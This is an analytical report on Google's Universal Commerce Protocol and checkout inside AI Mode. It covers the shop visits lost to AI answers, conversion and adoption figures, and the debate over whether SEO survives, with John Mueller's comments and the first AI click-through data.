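In the camera shop example, 1,000 people would have visited the shop, 30 of them to buy. If AI Mode answers the questions of 400 who were only browsing, the shop has 600 visits left, and if all 30 buyers then pay on Google, it has 570. The 400 is an invented figure, but checkout is unlikely to remove many more than 30 visits, because it mostly replaces visits by buyers, who are a small share of any shop's visitors. Those visits are the most valuable, so the shop has good reason to care about them. But turning down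 UCP would save at most 30 visits and would not bring back the other 400.

A publisher that earns its money from advertising suffers badly when AI answers replace visits, but checkout on Google hardly affects it. A shop may lose little from 400 fewer visitors if none of them would have bought anything, signed up or remembered its name.

Sellers can't yet measure the first loss with Google's reports, which count appearances in AI answers but not clicks. *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption* (Gillham, 2026) repeats a forecast that AI chatbots and agents would reduce search engine volume by 25% by 2026. That forecast concerns people who stop using search engines, not people who search on Google and never leave it.

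### Shoppers who arrive from AI assistants

Assistants also send shops some visitors. Prompted's *The Merchants are Trying to Tell You* summarizes an October 2025 study of 973 online shops by Maximilian Kaiser of the University of Hamburg and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance. They used a year of the shops' own data to compare 50,000 purchases by people who came from ChatGPT with 164 million purchases through traditional channels, or about one ChatGPT purchase for every 3,300 others. Gillham cites a study, possibly the same one, in which unpaid visits from AI models made up less than 0.2% of all sessions, about 200 times fewer than visits from Google's unpaid search results.

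Shopify reported in May that in the first quarter of 2026, visits from people referred by AI chatbots were more than eight times as high as a year earlier, and orders from them were nearly 13 times as high. Orders per visit must therefore have risen by up to about 60%. UCP Checker's *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026), which repeats these figures, warns that Shopify didn't disclose its method.

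Evidence on whether these visitors buy more than others points in both directions:

| Period | Comparison | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Visitors from AI against all other visitors | 49% lower |
| July 2025 | The same | 23% lower |
| January to March 2026 | Visitors from AI who start on a product page against unpaid search, on Shopify | About 50% higher |

The first two rows come from Gillham and the last from Shopify. Visitors from AI have probably become more likely to buy, but the rows don't form a single trend because the shops and the comparison groups differ.

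A higher conversion rate also doesn't mean that assistants create sales. In the camera example, the shop had 30 buyers among 1,000 visitors, or 3%. After AI Mode kept away 400 people who were only browsing, the shop still had 30 buyers, but among 600 visitors, or 5%. A similar effect may explain part of Shopify's result. Over half of its visits from AI began on a product page, compared with about a fifth of those from unpaid search, which suggests that many of these people had compared products before they arrived.

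In the break-even test, a high conversion rate on the shop's own site counts against checkout on Google. If 4.5% of visitors from AI buy instead of 3%, the camera shop earns 45 × $40 + $300 = $2,100 from a thousand of them, and Google's checkout would have to convert 5.25% to match that. Shopify's figures are encouraging for shops that want assistants to send them customers, but they don't show that the assistant should also take the payment.

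Holiday figures can also mislead. Gillham reports that AI and agents drove about $67 billion in sales and influenced a fifth of orders worldwide during Cyber Week in 2025, the latest complete holiday season. That share is much larger than 0.2% of visits because it includes personalized product recommendations and customer service conversations, which shops run on their own websites. If a shop's software suggests a coat and a shopper buys it, the sale could count as AI-influenced even if the shopper never opened a chatbot.

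### Checkout inside a chatbot

OpenAI tried something close to Google's checkout with Instant Checkout, which let people buy within ChatGPT from September 2025. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* says use by American consumers stayed "low and stagnant from debut to discontinuation". Activant Capital, an investment firm, says OpenAI shut the feature down within six months, citing a lack of flexibility, and went back to sending shoppers to retailers' sites to pay.

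This is the best evidence that a shorter path to payment doesn't guarantee the extra orders (*g*) needed to pass the break-even test. But it is a weak guide to Google's results, because Google already holds many shoppers' cards and addresses in Google Wallet and has put the buy button in ordinary search results, where people are used to looking for products. Neither Forrester's summary nor Activant Capital's gives a conversion rate. On its help page for sellers, Google says only that the Google Pay flow "may help to boost confidence and reduce basket abandonment".

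Gillham also cites a survey in which 51% of American consumers said they wouldn't trust AI at all to automate purchases. That matters less for Google's checkout, because a person still reviews and confirms the order.

Few large companies were offering such purchases by the summer. Flagship Advisory Partners (2026), a consultancy that follows 80 companies in the United States and Europe, including retailers and software firms, found that four, all American, supported agent-led checkout in August. No additional American retail brand in the group had announced anything about agent-led shopping since January.

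### How many sellers have adopted UCP

Rijo's September explainer of UCP included the line "just 26 sites have adopted" under its main picture. The number comes from PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* (2026), a May 21 report on a dashboard that Gillham's company, Originality.ai, released the same day. Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had used PublicWWW to scan more than three million websites for the UCP profile address, "/.well-known/ucp".

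Nine days earlier, UCP Checker had counted 5,294 shops with working profiles, about 200 times as many. The scan's method is the most likely explanation for the difference. PublicWWW searches the code of web pages, and a shop can publish a profile without mentioning the profile's address on any page. If the scan looked only for those mentions, it would have missed almost every shop with a profile.

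| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCP Checker | May 12 | Shops with a verified public profile | 5,294 |
| Originality.ai, in PPC Land | May 21 | Sites where a scan of over 3 million found the profile's address | 26 |
| Lumar | August 22 | Live profiles on 12 chosen sites | 4 |

UCP Checker's count of shops rose by 32% in a month, but the company attributed the rise to its own faster searching and said the shops "were always out there". Shopify's software ran 99% of the shops it counted. Only 45 of the 642 sites with custom-built shops that had attempted UCP had a profile that passed the checks, which supports the suspicion that small shops without Shopify will struggle to join.

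Both May figures are now badly out of date. Lumar, a company that checks websites for technical faults, reports in *UCP profile* (2026) that Shopify turned UCP on by default for every store on June 17. By the time Rijo's explainer repeated the figure of 26 in September, far more shops had a profile, although most of their owners had made no decision about it.

Lumar found profiles at Fenty Beauty, Steve Madden, Allbirds and Gymshark, which all use Shopify, but none at the large retailers Target, Walmart, Wayfair, Etsy and Nike. Yet all five of these large retailers sell through Google's checkout or its Universal Cart. Google asks each seller for the location of its profile, so it may be able to connect to shops that other companies' agents can't find in the usual way. For now, the open standard serves these retailers mainly as a connection to Google.

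A profile doesn't guarantee that an agent can buy anything. UCP Checker recorded about 1,250 test sessions in which AI models tried to shop, and 38% reached a checkout. The company cautions against reading this as a success rate for real shoppers, because developers use the tool to look for faults and newer models have replaced many of those it tested. In roughly half of the outright failures, the agent picked a size or color by an identifier that the shop's cart rejected, a problem shops can fix.

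None of these counts measures how many sellers have a buy button on Google. Google still chooses those sellers itself. A Shopify store can have a valid UCP profile without its owner knowing, and still be unable to sell anything in AI Mode without sending the shopper to its website.

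## Google's reply that SEO would survive

In the week UCP launched, Ramon Eijkemans, who works in SEO, warned colleagues on Bluesky that they were in serious trouble because "UCP takes over all optimizations." Eijkemans wrote that their clients could "only fulfill and pay ads", and predicted that content with nothing to sell would move away from search and behind paywalls. Eijkemans also thought some SEO specialists might move into "engineering feeds" and others into public relations.

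John Mueller of Google replied, "I disagree," though he added that with technology "it's always good to be nimble." He advised SEO specialists to help clients set up UCP for customers who want to buy through AI. "But it won't be the only way customers buy in the future," he wrote.

Search Engine Roundtable published both posts on January 15 under a headline in which Mueller says UCP "Won't Kill SEO". Neither Mueller nor Eijkemans had used those words. Whitey (2026) shared the article that evening in *Early Observations on UCP and the Direction of SEO*, a thread on the search forum WebmasterWorld, where the link appeared as "Google Says Universal Commerce Protocol Won't Kill SEO". That wording attributed to Google a reply in which one employee had said "I disagree".

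### How much weight Mueller's post carries

John Mueller is a Search Advocate at Google, according to his official company biography. He coordinates the company's Search Relations work, which connects search engineers with the people who build and optimize websites. His WordCamp Europe conference profile says he works with almost all of Google's search teams.

Mueller is therefore well placed to know whether ordinary SEO still matters in AI Mode. Neither profile mentions shopping or payments, so his forecast of how people will buy things deserves less weight. His post contains no figures and doesn't commit Google to anything. Google's written statement that a seller's choice of checkout doesn't affect its ranking is better evidence, because sellers can quote it to the company.

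Mueller may also have had more to say. In 2024 he complained that he couldn't "reply to things with nuance publicly" because SEO bloggers tended to take such replies out of context, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *I'm The Reason Googlers Don't Reply With Nuance* (2024).

### Eijkemans's predictions by December

The prediction that UCP would take over all optimization has not come true. Whether a product appears in AI Mode still depends mostly on ordinary ranking and Merchant Center data, both of which are older than UCP. The prediction does hold in a narrower form for shops that want to take orders through an agent, because good writing on a product page won't make up for mismatched product identifiers.

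The claim that shops could only fulfill orders and pay for ads was too strong. Shops still set their prices, appear in unpaid listings, and can use cart transfer to bring shoppers to their own sites. But Eijkemans was right that things are moving that way. Google has put ads in product grids that used to be free, which it could have done without UCP, and a shop that loses its place to an ad may have to buy one to get it back.

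The paywall prediction combines two claims: that sites with nothing to sell would lose search traffic, and that they would start charging readers. There is good evidence for the loss of traffic, but UCP didn't cause it. PPC Land lists several measurements:

- Chartbeat found that small publishers lost 60% of their search traffic in two years.
- SISTRIX found that AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries on ordinary results pages, cut the share of German searchers who clicked the top result from 27% to 11%.
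- Ahrefs studied 300,000 search terms and found that AI Overviews went with a 58% drop in click-through rates for top-ranking pages.
- Index Exchange found that 69% of publishers on its advertising platform had fewer opportunities to show ads in 2025 than a year earlier.

Ahrefs published its result a week before Google's checkout opened, and the Index Exchange figures cover the year before UCP existed.

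It is much less clear how many publishers have started charging, and nobody appears to have published a count of the paywalls added since January. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in June that she repeatedly sees publishers add a paywall and then notice a fall in traffic. "Yes, yes, that is what will happen if you charge," she said. Paywalls may explain some individual cases, but they don't explain the SISTRIX and Ahrefs results well, because both companies measured clicks on search results, and readers usually discover a paywall only after they click.

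A site can also charge readers and remain in search. Reid said Google was working on ways to highlight links to publications that a user already pays for when they appear in AI answers. Google's Preferred Sources feature puts a badge on links from sites a user has chosen. Google reports that people are twice as likely to click links with the badge, but someone who chooses a favorite site was probably more likely to click its links anyway.

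There is little evidence beyond opinion about the effect on SEO careers. In March, a WebmasterWorld member called Taran expected SEO work to shift further toward accurate feeds and structured data. Solis had predicted in *What UCP Means for Ecommerce SEO* that SEO staff would work more closely with engineers, operations teams and lawyers. Neither gave figures on jobs. Mueller's advice partly supports Eijkemans here, since setting up UCP for a client is closer to engineering feeds than to writing page titles.

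### What Mueller's reply leaves open

Mueller was right that AI checkout wouldn't be the only way to buy. Even in Google's Universal Cart, shoppers can move their items to the seller's site and pay there, as Google announced in May.

Mueller's statement gives no estimate of how many visits a shop will keep. A shop that sells 100 lamps a week through its website would hardly notice if five of those customers started buying in AI Mode, but if 80 did, it might have to rethink its website, mailing list and staffing. The statement would be true in either case. It also leaves out the visits that AI answers replace.

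Search Engine Roundtable agreed with Mueller and cited an earlier remark by Pichai that some people like physical stores, some like shopping online, and some will shop through agents. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because physical retail survived online shopping but many individual stores closed.

Mueller's advice to help clients set up UCP was also of limited use to most of them, because Google still decides which sellers can offer its checkout.

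### Other reactions in January

Jordan Koene, who runs the SEO consultancy Previsible, was more worried about the direction of AI shopping than about UCP. In *Google's Universal Commerce Protocol*, posted the day after the launch, Koene (2026) described the change as "visibility without a click and conversion without a website". Koene argued that AI companies want checkout inside their own products because it shows them exactly which sales they produced, and that this is more valuable to them than traffic.

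So far, the visibility half of Koene's phrase applies far more widely than the sales half. Many sites already appear in AI answers that people read without clicking, but sales without a website visit are still limited to the sellers and countries Google has allowed.

Koene also suspected that publicity had influenced the launch, which came on a Sunday, days after Microsoft introduced its Copilot checkout. Koene wrote that UCP might "quietly evolve, rebrand, or merge into something else". This hasn't happened, and Amazon and Microsoft have joined UCP's governing council, while Google has extended its checkout to more countries.

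Solis took a position between Eijkemans and Mueller. She expected UCP to expand the work of SEO for online shops without replacing it. She also warned that traffic was no longer a reliable measure of success, and said it was unclear whether more sales would make up for fewer direct visits. Her reply to the pessimists was more useful than Mueller's because she identified what a shop would have to measure.

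On WebmasterWorld, Whitey called UCP the biggest shift since the introduction of mobile and asked whether shops were gaining a way to sell more directly or "simply being re-intermediated at a deeper, less visible ...". Google already stood between shops and buyers when it sent people to shops through search results, and Whitey feared that it would now stand between them during the purchase as well.

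This worry has proved fairly accurate. The shop is still the seller of record, but Google controls access to the buy button and keeps the conversation that led to the sale. The shop loses the most visibility because it sees only the order.

Another member, Kendo, replied, "In plain English please?" Whitey answered in May that the change was less about SEO disappearing than about Google becoming an "AI transaction layer sitting between users and merchants". Whitey said the larger question was whether Google would come to dominate that layer, above both shops and affiliates, the websites that earn commissions by sending customers to shops.

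### Google's later statements

Google gave its most formal answer on May 15, when Mueller announced the company's guide to AI search. In the guide, Google asks whether SEO is still relevant to AI search and answers "In short, yes!" PPC Land described the guide as Google's first consolidated resource on the subject.

Google was less enthusiastic about UCP in the guide than Mueller had been in January. The guide suggests that site owners look into features for AI agents if these are relevant to their business and they have "extra time". The difference may come from the audience. Mueller was answering a post about clients who sell things, while Google wrote the guide for all site owners.

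In a post that Search Engine Roundtable collected, SEO specialist Lily Ray summarized the guide by calling SEO "still the foundation for AI search". Another practitioner, Pedro Dias, guessed that "the GEO bros will not be happy". GEO stands for generative engine optimization, a name some consultants use for work aimed specifically at AI answers.

Mueller gave similar advice for the rest of the year. In June he discussed LLMs.txt, a text file that many publishers had added to their sites, hoping AI systems would find them. Shopifreaks' *Google's John Mueller says LLMs.txt won't make sites discoverable by AI* (2026) reported his view that discovery and ranking still depend on a site's ordinary HTML pages. One of the format's creators had told him it was meant to help an AI that already knew a site find more of its pages. Mueller also considered such files untrustworthy because site owners can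 claim anything in them.

In an October interview, Mueller compared mass-produced AI articles to older tricks such as hiding white text on a white background. He said such methods can work until search systems learn to recognize them. Schwartz (2026) reported in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Mueller advised aiming for pages that will still be worth showing to searchers years from now. Mueller also said that traditional technical work remained relevant, Montti (2026) reported in *Google Says Technical SEO Remains Key For AI SEO*.

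Reid was more specific about which sites might lose visits. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a November interview in which she said that people "want AI and the web". She saw little use for a web page that only gives the time zone in Japan, but thought people who enjoy fashion blogs would keep reading them. By that logic, AI could more easily replace a shop's page that only repeats the manufacturer's description of a kettle than one with the shop's own test of how well the kettle keeps water warm.

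She had gone further in June, saying that someone who previously read only a headline might now get what they wanted from an AI Overview. Google was thus acknowledging that AI answers replace some visits. She also said that people who do click tend to stay longer, which could help a shop if those visitors are more likely to buy.

These statements match Mueller's view that SEO work will continue, and they don't contradict his forecast about how people will buy. Google needs websites to keep publishing pages its AI can use, so it has a reason to encourage site owners.

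Google's presentation to investors in the fall left some observers less confident. *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search* (Montti, 2026) said the future Google described could leave classic search "on the margins". *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) concluded that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search were becoming one product. If so, Google's advice to treat AI search as part of ordinary SEO makes sense, but shops left out of an AI answer might also have fewer ordinary results to fall back on.

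### The first click figures

Search Console's reports on AI features at first left out clicks. On December 1, Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google had added clicks, groups of related searches and each site's share of impressions.

Google presented the new data optimistically, saying that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*). Most of the sites that Wilson-Beales checked did not have a higher rate in the AI features. A separate report, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026), describes a check of ten sites in which the combined click-through rate for AI features was less than half the rate for web search.

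Google's statement and the ten-site result can both be true. Google counts every site equally, while a combined rate gives more weight to sites with more impressions. Suppose there are only two sites:

| | Site A | Site B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate in search overall | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Impressions in AI features | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks from AI features | 60 | 90 | 150 |
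| Click-through rate in AI features | 6% | 1% | 1.5% |

Five of the ten sites do better in AI features, but the combined click-through rate for all ten is less than half the rate for search overall. Ten sites are also too few to represent the web. In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Schwartz (2026) found that some site owners reported worse rates, some similar and some better. Schwartz thought the result depended on whether a search gave people a reason to click.

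A higher click-through rate doesn't necessarily mean more visits. If 1,000 people see a shop's page in ordinary results and 4% click, the shop gets 40 visits. If Google then answers the question itself and shows the link to only 500 people, a rate of 5% brings 25 visits. Visits can also rise while the rate falls, if enough more people see the link. Wilson-Beales found that AI impressions rose on every site while click-through rates fell on most.

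Google now advises site owners to study pages with high click-through rates for lessons they can apply elsewhere, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*. That may help a shop improve its pages, but Wilson-Beales points out that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced, because they don't count people who would have visited if Google had shown only links. A shop can get a rough idea by comparing its total visits from Google with those of earlier years, though changes in demand, advertising and competition will also affect the result.
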